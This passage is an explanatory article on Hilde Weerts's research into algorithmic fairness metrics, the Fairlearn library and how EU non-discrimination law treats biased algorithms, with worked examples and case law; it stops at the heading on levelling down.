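# Hilde Weerts on algorithmic fairness, EU non-discrimination law and AI Act standards

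## Who is Hilde Weerts, and how is an algorithm's fairness measured?

Hilde Weerts is a machine learning researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) in the Netherlands. She studies the fairness of algorithms that make or support decisions about people, such as which applicants get an interview or which benefit claims an inspector checks. Computer scientists have proposed many formulas for measuring fairness. Weerts examines, sometimes with legal scholars, what those formulas measure and how closely they match what counts as discrimination under European Union law.

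A fairness metric is a formula that measures how far an algorithm's outcomes differ between people or groups. Most metrics compare groups defined by a protected characteristic, which is a trait, such as sex or ethnic origin, that the law forbids as a basis for unequal treatment. Metrics differ in what they require to be equal, such as the share of each group that the algorithm selects or how often it makes mistakes about each group. A system can do well on one metric and badly on another, so whoever picks the metric also decides which inequalities are acceptable.

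### Career and early work

Weerts has a background in industrial engineering and computer science and worked as an AI engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e), according to SciPy 2021's *Hilde Weerts*, a speaker profile from a scientific computing conference. She already had that job when she began her doctorate. She told Cursor, the university's news site, that this let her design the research herself, without the time pressure of a temporary contract (*Home Stretch*). She received the PhD with honours in May 2025 and was an assistant professor by April 2026, according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. She also helped organise the 2025 European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, which brought computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to Eindhoven that summer, and is the first-listed author of its overview paper in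 *Fourth European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (EWAF’25)* (Weerts, Pechenizkiy and colleagues, 2025).

Weerts's engineering background shows in an example she gave in a 2023 interview, Cursor's *The future of AI*. She said that predicting when a train will need maintenance is an excellent use of machine learning because anyone can establish whether a train has broken down. Whether somebody is a good employee can't be established in the same way. She also said that harms already occurring worried her more than artificial general intelligence or human extinction.

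An early study by Weerts examined explanations rather than fairness. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP helps people catch a model's mistakes. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) splits a single prediction into contributions from each input, showing which facts about a person raised or lowered the score. Participants judged whether alerts, cases that a model had marked as positive, were correct. Bank fraud analysts do similar work, but the 159 participants were mostly students. The first experiment had 102 undergraduates, and the second had 57 people, mainly graduate and doctoral students.

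The undergraduates judged ten people who the model predicted would earn more than $50,000 a year. They saw each case twice, first with only the model's confidence score and then with a SHAP explanation. They were right 59% of the time without the explanation and 61% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. The second experiment, on whether pupils at two Portuguese schools would pass mathematics, also found no significant effect on accuracy or mental effort. However, the explanations affected what participants paid attention to. For one pupil, 11 of 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of 20 who did not.

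The study is seven years old and tested students on simplified tasks, so it is weak evidence about working analysts. The closest later finding comes from a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, cited in *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023). Machine learning practitioners in that study tended to take the output of interpretability tools at face value instead of using it to start an inquiry.

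### Types of harm and sources of bias

Weerts's lecture notes, *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), start from the harm an algorithm can do and distinguish six types, which can overlap. Allocation harm is an unfair distribution of opportunities, resources or information, as when a CV filter picks men more often than women. If the filter also rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, it works less well for women, which is a quality-of-service harm. An image search for "CEO" that returns mostly white men causes stereotyping harm. Denigration harm is caused by insulting output, such as a photo tagger labelling people as gorillas. Representation harm means that a group is over- or under-represented, for instance because investigators scrutinise it too heavily for welfare fraud. Procedural harm concerns how a decision is made, as when nobody tells the applicant that an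 algorithm was involved or there is no way to appeal.

Most metrics address only the first two, so a system can score perfectly on any of these metrics and still insult people or leave them no recourse.

Deleting the protected characteristic from the data does little to prevent unfairness. Amazon once trained a CV filter that did not explicitly use applicants' gender, but it still marked down CVs with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", because it had learned from a history of hiring mostly men. The word served as a proxy, a variable that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. Weerts gives two reasons why developers cannot just remove every proxy. Variables that each reveal little about gender may reveal it in combination, and many proxies also contain information that the model needs for its task.

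Bias can enter at every stage of development, starting with the formulation of the problem. At this stage, developers choose the target variable, which is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict and often a stand-in for what the user wants to know. Weerts gives the example of an American health care system that used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. Because unequal access had kept spending on Black patients low, the system consistently underestimated their needs. Developers can also go wrong at this stage by overlooking the person who makes the final decision, such as a judge who reads a risk score, or by building a model where a simpler solution would do.

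The data can also cause problems. A dataset may contain too few members of a group for the model to learn from, or the people who collected it may have measured groups differently. For example, a fraud analyst who checks one group more often will find more fraud there. Historical bias is harder to deal with because it takes two forms. Past decision-makers may have been prejudiced, so the records misstate who was suitable. Or the records may be accurate but reflect a society in which some people had fewer chances to become suitable. The two forms can look identical in the data, though they arguably call for different responses.

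Later stages add more errors. A single model can work poorly for some groups when patterns in the data differ between groups. For example, the relation between a blood test result and glucose levels can vary by sex and ethnicity. Standard evaluation treats every mistake as equally harmful, although a rejection hurts an unemployed applicant more than an employed one. After deployment, a system can also lead to new data that seem to confirm its predictions. Weerts imagines two neighbourhoods with the same true crime rate, where police happen to have recorded slightly more crime in the first. Guided by a predictive model, police send more officers there, the officers record more crime, and retraining the model on the new records widens the gap.

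### What each metric requires

In the definitions, R is the algorithm's output, with R = 1 when it selects somebody. Y is the true outcome, with Y = 1 when the person has the property in question, and A is the person's group. P(R = 1 | A = a) is the selection rate of group a, the share of the group that the algorithm selects.

Demographic parity requires selection rates to be equal across groups: P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R = 1) for every a. Under this requirement, no difference between the groups justifies selecting one more often. Someone could defend that by arguing that the groups do not really differ, or that they differ only because of an injustice the decision should not pass on. But when the base rate, the share of a group that truly has the predicted property, varies between groups, even a model that selected exactly the people with that property would violate demographic parity.

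Conditional demographic parity applies the same requirement only among people who share some factor F thought to justify differences: P(R = 1 | F = f, A = a) = P(R = 1 | F = f). Suppose women earn less than men on average but also work fewer hours. Equal average incomes would mean higher hourly pay for women, so one might compare only people with similar hours. The choice of factor can reverse a conclusion. In 1973, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, largely because women applied more often to programmes that rejected most applicants. Within programmes, women's admission rates were not generally lower. This measure assumes that the factor is a legitimate reason for a difference. If an employer has been steering women into part-time work, comparing only people with similar hours hides the effect of that steering on women's incomes.

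Equalised odds can be read as a special case in which the factor is the true outcome: P(R = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(R = 1 | Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0. It requires groups to have equal false negative rates (the share of actual positives that the algorithm misses) and equal false positive rates (the share of actual negatives that it selects). On this view, a difference in selection rates is acceptable as far as it follows from a difference in the outcome. The measure's usefulness therefore depends on how well the target variable records the outcome. If the outcome is taken from arrest records, for example, any flaws in how arrests were made will carry over into the measure.

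Calibration applies to risk scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. A score is calibrated if, for example, exactly 30% of the people who receive a score of 0.3 turn out to be positive. As a fairness requirement, calibration must hold within each group, so that a given score means the same for everyone. Higher average scores for one group are then justified if its members have the recorded outcome more often. Like equalised odds, calibration assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate.

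Two further notions of fairness compare individuals. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar predictions, whatever their group. This needs a measure of similarity, for example the distance between two people on a graph of age against income, and the choice of measure determines which differences can justify different predictions. Counterfactual fairness asks whether the prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. The developer needs a causal model of how group membership affects education, income and other characteristics. Differences in predictions are acceptable only if, according to that model, they do not stem from group membership. The data alone cannot determine the model's structure, and Weerts also doubts whether it is always clear what it means for somebody to have "belonged" to a different group when membership is part of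 who they are. For *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in and around the Dutch public sector and found that they hardly used these two notions. All 14 looked at selection rates and, where they could, at error rates.

### A worked example

An example in the same report shows why the metrics conflict. An organisation uses a model that selects 40% of men and 20% of women for checks on rule-breaking. A fairness metric can express this gap as a difference of 20 percentage points or a ratio of 0.5. The organisation suspects that men break the rule more often, so it looks at offenders and non-offenders separately. The model selects 60% of male offenders, 50% of female offenders and 10% of non-offenders of either sex.

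The report does not give the base rates, but they can be calculated from these figures. If p is the share of a group that broke the rule, the group's selection rate is p times the rate for those who broke it plus (1 − p) times the rate for those who did not. For men, 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4, which gives p = 0.6. For women, 0.5p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.2, which gives p = 0.25. So 60% of the men and 25% of the women broke the rule.

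The model does not satisfy equalised odds, because it misses half of the female offenders and 40% of the male ones. If a developer fixes this by raising the selection rate among female offenders to 60%, the error rates match. The overall selection rate for women becomes 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 22.5%, still far below the 40% for men.

| | Men | Women | Women after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 25% | 25% |
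| Selected, among offenders | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Selected, among non-offenders | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Selected overall | 40% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Offenders among those selected | 90% | 62.5% | 66.7% |

Fine-tuning cannot close the remaining gap in selection rates while equalised odds holds. When error rates are equal across groups, this gap equals the gap in base rates (35 points) multiplied by the difference between the rates at which the model selects offenders and non-offenders (0.6 − 0.1), or 17.5 points. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the model selects offenders and non-offenders at the same rate, which would make the model useless for telling them apart.

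The model could achieve demographic parity by selecting more women or fewer men, but both options have drawbacks. To select 40% of women, it would have to select at least 20% of innocent women even if it caught every female offender, twice the rate for innocent men. Reducing the share of men selected to 22.5%, without changing how many innocent men are selected, would mean catching about 31% of male offenders instead of 60%.

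The bottom row of the table also shows a conflict with calibration. The example has no scores, but for a yes-or-no output, the share of selected people who actually offended is a similar measure. After the change, one in ten selected men is innocent, compared with one in three selected women. An inspector who treats every selection as equally strong evidence will be wrong about women more often. Weerts and colleagues cite proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova that many fairness requirements cannot be met at the same time, and they add that each metric rests on its own empirical and moral assumptions.

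Which requirement to give up depends on where the 60% and the 25% come from. If men do break the rule more often, there is a good case for equalised odds. If inspectors have spent years scrutinising men more closely, the base rates and error rates partly reflect that scrutiny. Often an organisation cannot tell, because it knows the true outcome only for people it has already checked. Checking a random sample would help, but Weerts's interviewees found that hard to defend to inspectors who regard most such checks as a waste of time.

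Sample size matters too. If only ten of the CVs come from women, selecting one more woman changes their selection rate by ten percentage points. In a dataset of many thousands, a difference of 0.1 percentage points can be statistically significant but practically unimportant.

### Fairlearn

Much of this measurement can be done with free software. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, describes an open source project built around a Python library. The project began at Microsoft in 2018, when Miroslav Dudík released code to accompany a research paper, and has had independent governance since 2021. Weerts is the first author of the 2023 paper and was one of the project's six maintainers at the time. She also worked on teaching, and notes from a Fairlearn working group around 2022 record her helping to set priorities for the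 learning objectives.

The library's main tool performs what the paper calls disaggregated evaluation. A user supplies the true outcomes, the model's predictions, each person's group and one or more measures, such as the false negative rate. The tool calculates each measure separately for each group, and can also calculate the differences or ratios between groups. For the risk model above, it would return the 40% and 20% figures and the 20-point difference between them. The library also has functions that compute how far a model departs from demographic parity or equalised odds, and one that plots several models to compare their performance and fairness.

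A second part of the library contains mitigation algorithms, which alter the data, the training or the predictions to make a chosen metric more equal across groups. The third part is teaching material. The user guide pairs code examples with discussions of whether a variable measures what it is supposed to, and it describes fairness problems in popular practice datasets. The example notebooks are meant to describe realistic uses with real harms to people.

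Fairlearn is still active, though recent changes are modest. It now lists nine maintainers, including Weerts. Version 0.13.0, from October 2025, added another method for transforming data before training. The package listing piwheels' *fairlearn* dates version 0.14.0 to 7 June 2026. The release notes in Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* list mainly maintenance changes, such as support for a newer version of Python.

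Weerts and colleagues are unusually frank for a software paper about what the software cannot do. They write that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee that it is fair, and that sometimes the right decision is not to deploy it. They also keep legal terms out of the documentation because they see fairness in AI as related to anti-discrimination law but distinct from it.

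## When does an unfair algorithm break EU non-discrimination law?

Courts decide case by case whether an unfair algorithm breaks EU non-discrimination law, using a four-part test. The law does not set a threshold for fairness metrics. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) apply this test to well-known examples of algorithmic unfairness. Weerts and Raphaële Xenidis, of Sciences Po Law School, contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Fabien Tarissan, Henrik Palmer Olsen and Mykola Pechenizkiy.

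### The legal test

In EU law, direct discrimination means treating somebody less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected characteristic. It requires no intention and covers implicit bias, as Kelly-Lyth (2025) notes in *Algorithmic discrimination*, a set of slides on litigation.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. In *Kalliri*, applicants to the police had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule did not mention sex, but it excluded far more women than men. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, treated it as a matter of indirect discrimination.

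The law must also protect the characteristic in the relevant area of life. In employment, EU directives cover racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, they cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex. Income and social class are not on either list, so a model can disadvantage poor people without breaching the directives. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer, open-ended list, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law.

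The claimant needs prima facie evidence, meaning enough to justify a presumption of discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the defendant, who must show that no discrimination occurred. Statistics can help the claimant but are not required, and a defendant's refusal to disclose information can also help shift the burden.

A defendant accused of indirect discrimination can still offer an objective justification by showing that the rule serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. If a less discriminatory rule would achieve the same aim, the defendant must use that one. Direct discrimination has no such general defence, only a few exceptions listed in legislation.

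The line between direct and indirect discrimination therefore determines who bears the burden of an inequality. In *Test-Achats*, the Court ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, so insurers had to give up a variable that helps predict claims. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the contrasting example of a ride-hailing company whose face recognition makes more errors for some populations. If a court regards this as indirect discrimination, the company can argue that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe. If that argument succeeds, the burden falls on the people the system fails to recognise.

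### Three cases that fit the law badly

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal looks like the simplest of the 2023 paper's three cases, because the tax administration's risk model explicitly used Dutch citizenship as a factor. Applicants without it could get higher risk scores, which made a manual check more likely. Over a decade, the administration wrongly accused parents of fraud, and the government resigned over this in January 2021.

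However, nationality is not a protected characteristic under the directives. The Dutch Data Protection Authority instead applied the Charter through the EU's data protection law, which requires fair processing of personal data. It found the use of nationality discriminatory but, as Weerts and colleagues point out, analysed the case as indirect discrimination. Eligibility for the benefit depended partly on lawful residence, so the administration could have used a factor that combined nationality with registration in a Dutch municipality or a valid residence permit.

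A lawyer could instead argue that nationality was a proxy for ethnic origin, but *Jyske Finans* (2017) makes that difficult. In that case, a credit institution had demanded an extra identity check from an EU citizen born outside the EU. The Court held that this was not direct discrimination because country of birth was not inseparably linked to ethnic origin.

The childcare case also shows how hard it is to gather evidence. Parents who asked for their files received page after page of blacked-out text. This secrecy can help shift the burden of proof, but only if someone already suspects discrimination and brings a claim.

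Amazon's CV filter, which marked down the word "women's", is hard to classify as direct or indirect discrimination. Amazon said it never used the filter, so Weerts and colleagues assume that a company deployed it in the EU. Sex was not an input, but in *Dekker* (1990), the Court held that rejecting somebody because of pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. One could say the same of attending a women's college. *Jyske Finans* supports the opposite conclusion, and the Court has never set out clearly which proxies make discrimination direct.

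If a court treated the case as indirect discrimination, the company could defend the filter by pointing to its accuracy. That defence may be weak, because accuracy here means agreement with past hiring decisions, and a model that copies prejudiced recruiters will score well. A model can also perform worse in use than in testing. To expose these weaknesses, a rejected applicant would need to know how the company collected its data and trained the model.

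*Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, concerns errors rather than selection. They found that commercial systems that identify gender from photos failed far more often for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, mainly because the training data contained too few darker-skinned women. Whether EU law applies depends on what the system is used for. If people must pass a face check to get a service, a higher error rate can deny them access, and the directives may cover that.

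A Dutch student brought a complaint of this kind in 2022. She said that the face check in her university's online exam software often failed, apparently because of her dark skin. In an interim judgement, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that her experience, together with research on face recognition, was prima facie evidence of indirect racial discrimination. The university therefore had to prove that it had not discriminated, though the institute had not yet found that it had.

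It is less clear whether a product that works worse for one group is discriminatory when it does not control access to anything else. Weerts and colleagues think a broad reading of "access" could cover it, but they acknowledge there is little case law. The finding about darker-skinned women raises a further problem, because the disadvantage was greatest where race and sex combined. In *Parris*, which concerned age and sexual orientation, the Court refused to find combined discrimination when the claimant could not prove discrimination on either ground separately.

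### Why the case law yields no threshold

*Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that employees needed two years in a job before they could claim compensation for unfair dismissal. In the workforce, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court said these figures did not appear, on their face, to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men could meet it.

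A ratio of 0.89 between two groups' rates may not be safe. In the same figures, 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women failed the condition, so women were about 38% more likely to be excluded. The Court also left open the possibility that smaller gaps could count if they persist over a long period.

Other judgments use the share of women among the people affected. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell list cases in which figures of 80%, 87% and 87.9% were enough for a presumption of discrimination. In another case, an Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court, thought 60% would probably not be enough. More often the Court uses phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more", and sometimes it needs no statistics. When a German rule gave preference to job applicants who had done military service, the Court found the disadvantage to women self-evident,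 because only men had to serve.

Weerts and colleagues find a principle behind these decisions in *YS v NK*. Austria had cut some large occupational pensions and blocked increases to them, mostly affecting men. In *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 7 May 2020*, Kokott (2020) considered whether this indirectly discriminated against men. In the passages Weerts and colleagues quote, she attributes any larger effect on men to men still earning more and holding more management posts. Because the cuts did not worsen existing inequality between the sexes, she thought the requirements for justifying them were lower. Weerts and colleagues infer that indirect discrimination concerns rules that reinforce inequality without justification, rather than every imbalance.

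This is a plausible reading of the opinion, but the judgment gives it less support. In *YS v NK* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union told the national court to compare the percentages of men and women affected, among those whose pensions the legislation covered. If the percentage was considerably higher for men, that would be evidence of indirect discrimination unless the legislation had an objective justification. The Court then accepted, subject to the national court's checks, that Austria was legitimately aiming to secure the long-term funding of pensions and narrow the gap between large and small ones. It did not adopt Kokott's argument about existing inequality. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, so a developer could not safely rely on that argument.

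Weerts and colleagues argue that "the law is not a decision tree" (a flow chart of questions that leads to a verdict) because the answers to the four-part test depend on value judgements that no statute settles in advance. When an employer bans visible religious signs, for example, the result depends largely on which groups the court compares. If it compares religious employees with non-religious ones, the ban looks like indirect discrimination at most, because many religious employees are unaffected. If it compares employees whose religion requires visible clothing with everyone else, the ban looks much more like direct discrimination, because it disadvantages one well-defined group and nobody else.

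The law also has several aims, including redressing historical injustice, distributing opportunities and accommodating different ways of life. These aims can call for either identical or different treatment. Weerts and colleagues therefore want developers to ask why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right, and who should bear the burden of inequality, before deciding what value a metric should have. Their account describes the case law well, but it gives developers little to check before releasing a system.

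### Should courts have a common first measure?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell read the case law in much the same way. They call the Court's approach "contextual equality" and regard its flexibility as intentional and valuable. But they worry that a company allowed to choose its own metric could pick the one that makes its system look best, and that the people affected may never notice that an algorithm has treated them worse. A job applicant may sense an interviewer's prejudice, for example, but usually has no evidence of unfair treatment when a filter removes their CV.

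Wachter and colleagues propose that everyone start from the same statistic, conditional demographic disparity, which measures how far a system departs from conditional demographic parity. It compares the make-up of the group that gained with that of the group that lost out, among people who share a factor that might justify a difference. They base this on *Seymour-Smith*, where the Court said that the "best approach" was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the condition with the same proportions for women. They concede that the Court has often looked at only one group, but it repeated its advice in *YS v NK* in 2020.

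A 2024 ruling is also compatible with their proposal. Under a German collective agreement, part-time employees received overtime pay only for hours beyond a full-time employee's monthly total. Angene (2024) reports in *ECJ ruling on overtime pay of part-time employees* that the Court found indirect gender discrimination. Women were also the majority of the full-time staff, but according to Nautech News' *Equal treatment in matters of employment and social security*, the unaffected group need not consist mainly of men. Comparing the two groups can still reveal a disadvantage to women, because women may be a majority of both but a larger share of the part-timers.

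Wachter and colleagues do not claim that their measure, conditional demographic disparity, can identify illegal discrimination. Judges would still decide which factors to take into account and how large a disparity is acceptable. This position is close to that of Weerts and colleagues, who do not rule out statistics as evidence. But Wachter and colleagues start from the argument that a shared measure makes evidence comparable and prevents companies from choosing a flattering one, while Weerts and colleagues stress that every metric already involves a decision about what should be equal. In conditional demographic disparity, that decision is made by choosing which factors to take into account.

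A common measure would most help claimants who now have no figures. It would have helped less in *Seymour-Smith*, where the Court already had the relevant percentages and the question was whether the gap between them mattered.

### When does using a proxy count as direct discrimination?

In the 2024 paper, Weerts, Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, Reuben Binns and Jeremias Adams-Prassl challenge Wachter and colleagues' expectation that direct discrimination by automated systems will be rare. They focus on criteria inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, such as pregnancy in *Dekker*, and propose that a claimant show two things.

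The claimant must show proxy capacity, meaning that the model contains a criterion with such a link. No court has explicitly required the link to be deterministic, but Weerts and her co-authors infer from the cases that it has to be, and that a statistical association is not enough. Courts often test the link by asking whether the criterion would have applied to the person "but for" the protected characteristic. A woman can say that she would not be pregnant but for her sex. Where the law prohibits same-sex marriage, a same-sex couple can say that they would be married but for their sexual orientation.

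The claimant must also show proxy use, meaning that the criterion significantly influenced the outcome and led to less favourable treatment. A photo may reveal skin colour, for example, but a model that analyses photos does not necessarily use that information to treat anyone less favourably.

The main example uses the *Adult* dataset, which covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. Developers use it to practise predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. One variable records each person's relationship to the householder. Weerts and colleagues measured its association with sex using mutual information, which here runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). The result was only 0.271, but a breakdown by category shows why that figure is misleading.

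| Relationship | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |

"Husband" and "wife" identify a person's sex almost perfectly, while the other categories are mixed and pull down the average. The words are also gendered, which provides an obvious "but for" explanation. The authors doubt that a court would accept country of birth as a proxy for race, even though all 23 people in the dataset born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. The sample is tiny, and *Jyske Finans* rules out assuming that everyone from a country has the same ethnic origin.

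To test for proxy use, an auditor could change only the word "wife" to "husband" in a woman's record and run the model again. If her score rises enough to change the decision, she has evidence of direct discrimination. The same method could reveal whether a CV filter penalises the word "women's".

Combinations of variables are harder to test. If a school admitted only boys until a certain year, neither attendance nor age alone reveals an applicant's sex, but the two together may. An auditor can look for such combinations by training a second model to predict sex from the other variables. It is unclear how complicated a combination the courts would accept as a proxy.

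Some philosophers and social scientists object to the "but for" question, as they do to counterfactual fairness, because nobody can change a person's race or sex and keep the rest of the person the same. The paper acknowledges the problem but follows the courts, which routinely imagine how someone else would have fared. The objection matters little for words like "husband" and "wife", but much more for a writing style or a pattern of pixels, where nobody can say exactly what the version for another sex or skin colour would be.

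The case law also doesn't fully fit the deterministic reading. British courts require an exact correspondence, so that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic. The EU Court was less strict in *WABE* (2021). It said a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct religious discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons.

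A later ruling on Danish public housing casts further doubt on the reading. Danish law requires a reduction in public family housing in certain deprived areas where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than 50% of residents for five years. Some tenants in these areas lost their leases. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a press release on the judgment of 18 December 2025, neither nationality nor country of birth is enough on its own to establish ethnic origin, which is in line with *Jyske Finans*. But a criterion that covers several ethnic origins can still be inseparably linked to ethnic origin, and the documents behind a law can help to show this.

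The Danish criterion concerns the majority of an area's residents, so a tenant of Danish origin can lose a home because of who the neighbours are. The link between the criterion and each person it affects is therefore far from deterministic. This suggests that context can matter more than the 2024 framework allows, and it might help claimants challenge models that score people by neighbourhood.

The ruling supports the 2023 paper's view that the line between direct and indirect discrimination is hard to predict. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), the Advocate General concluded that the Danish law discriminated directly but could also be classed as indirect discrimination. The Court left the Danish court to decide which it was. In *Access to Public Housing in Denmark Before the CJEU*, Greco calls the judgment a missed opportunity, though she notes that a presumption of direct discrimination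 would oblige the Danish ministry to prove that its criteria were unrelated to ethnic origin. Claimants in that case could point to what politicians wrote when they drafted the law. Someone challenging a trained model would have to look for similar evidence in design documents, if the developer kept any and a court ordered their release.

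## Do technical corrections prevent discrimination, and does EU law allow them?

Technical corrections can prevent discrimination when they address the cause of the inequality, such as a lack of data about one group. Equalising a fairness metric across groups does not guarantee this and can leave people worse off. Corrections that fix bad records or weak predictions are probably lawful under EU law, but those that favour lower-scoring members of one group over higher-scoring members of another may conflict with the Court of Justice's rulings on quotas.

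### How the corrections work

Fairness-aware machine learning techniques, such as Fairlearn's mitigation algorithms, change the data, the training or the predictions so that a model satisfies a fairness metric. Most treat fairness as an optimisation problem, in which the software looks for the most accurate model that keeps the metric within a limit, called a constraint. For example, a developer might require that selection rates differ by no more than five percentage points.

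Before training, a developer can alter the dataset until sex and selection are no longer correlated, so that the model has no such pattern to learn. During training, the software can add a penalty for errors about people with a migration background, which pushes the model towards equal accuracy for everyone. After training, a developer can keep the model and change how its scores lead to decisions. Weerts's example is a lower cut-off for applicants over fifty, so that more of them are selected.

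This cut-off, the decision threshold, reflects how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) use a standard formula to show this in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*. If the scores are calibrated and correct decisions have no downside, the best threshold is t = c(FP) / (c(FP) + c(FN)), where c(FP) is how bad it is to wrongly select somebody and c(FN) is how bad it is to wrongly pass somebody over. If both mistakes are equally bad, t is 0.5. If missing a good candidate is four times as bad as wasting an interview, t is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. An employer who uses 0.5 for men and 0.2 for women is treating missing a good female candidate as four times as bad as missing a good male candidate, if a wasted interview is equally bad for both.

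Developers rarely make that judgement openly, because the software usually picks the thresholds. It searches for the combination that satisfies the constraint with the smallest loss of accuracy.

### Why the cause of a gap matters

A fairness constraint specifies what must be equal but little about how to achieve it. An employer could equalise selection rates by interviewing the least qualified women, who would then fail the next round. In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts and colleagues borrow this example from Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors. They think that software that also optimises for accuracy is unlikely to produce such an extreme solution, but that milder versions are hard to spot. *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong* (2024) uses the term "cherry-picking" for selecting people only to satisfy a metric. In *Cherry on the Cake* (2025), Favier and Calders also reject the idea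 that fairness is an optimisation problem.

Weerts's main objection is that the optimisation only shrinks the gap between groups, whatever caused it. Two groups can have different error rates because the model predicts less well for one of them, because the target variable is a poor record of the truth, or because unequal treatment in society has led to real differences between them.

If the model predicts poorly for one group, the developer needs better information about that group. This could mean more records, or variables that matter especially for that group, such as a history of gestational diabetes when predicting heart disease in women. The developer can also compare candidate models on each group separately, since models with the same overall accuracy can differ in how well they predict for a minority. Moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing another.

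If the target variable is the problem, the organisation should measure something else. A health system that has been predicting the cost of care could predict validated biomarkers instead. A fraud team that has only inspected suspicious cases could inspect a random sample. Equalising error rates is unreliable when the target variable is flawed. If prejudice against women influenced past hiring, nobody knows which rejected applicants deserved an interview, so the correction may select the women who deserved one only by luck.

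Technical corrections alone cannot remedy real inequality, because somebody has to decide which differences should count. Weerts gives the example of using cash as a risk factor for fraud. Some people consider it proportionate, while others think the link is too weak because there are many honest reasons to pay in cash. Sometimes an organisation can act outside the model. If inspectors keep selecting members of one group because those members do not know about a payment obligation, telling them about it may reduce the gap.

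Weerts supports this objection mostly with reasoning and examples. *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (2025), a paper from the Eindhoven workshop she helped organise, uses experiments. The researchers took real datasets with little discrimination, added known amounts of bias to the labels or to the selection of people, and compared models with and without corrections. They say that the type of bias affects how well a correction works. But outside an experiment, developers usually do not know which type of bias their data contains.

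### When is a correction justified?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a 2025 journal article, Weerts, Lambèr Royakkers and Mykola Pechenizkiy argue that fairness metrics are particularly vulnerable to this problem. They ask when a metric describes a fair outcome, and then whether enforcing it would produce one.

Weerts and her co-authors start from a framework by Hertweck and colleagues with four stages: a person's innate potential, the abilities the person develops, the data that record those abilities, and the model's prediction. Inequality can enter at each step between them. Poor schooling can keep people from developing their potential, biased appraisals can produce inaccurate records of their abilities, and a weak model can predict poorly from the data. Weerts and her co-authors add a fifth stage, utility, which is how much the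 prediction helps or harms the person.

This fifth stage matters because being selected does not always benefit a person. Any qualified applicant benefits from a job interview. In that case, if two groups have equal potential but unjust circumstances have held one back, there is a moral case for demographic parity. But suppose a model predicts a deadly disease whose treatment has severe side effects, and one group has the disease more often because its members live where healthy food is hard to get. That is also unjust, but demographic parity would mean diagnosing fewer people in that group, so some who need treatment would not get it.

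The table sets out the conditions under which Weerts and colleagues think a metric, and separate thresholds for each group, could be defended.

| Cause of the gap | Metric that could be fair | Could separate thresholds help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust circumstances | Demographic parity, if potential is equal and everyone benefits from selection; sometimes equalised odds, if the benefit depends on accuracy | Yes, if the correction matches the disadvantage |
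| Faulty measurement | Demographic parity, if the true base rates are equal | Yes, if the fault affects everyone in the group about equally |
| Weak prediction for one group | Equalised odds, if the recorded outcomes are accurate | They cannot improve the predictions |

Suppose biased managers have marked every woman down by five points. A woman who scores 65 is then as good as a man who scores 70, and a threshold five points lower for women holds both to the same standard. If the managers marked down only some women, the lower threshold would also help women whose scores were already correct.

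These conditions are hard to check in practice. The paper's examples are deliberately simple and cover only a model's immediate effects. Weerts and her co-authors also doubt that machine learning developers have the moral authority to decide who deserves what. They want organisations to be open about the moral reasons for such choices, including choices that look purely technical.

### Levelling down

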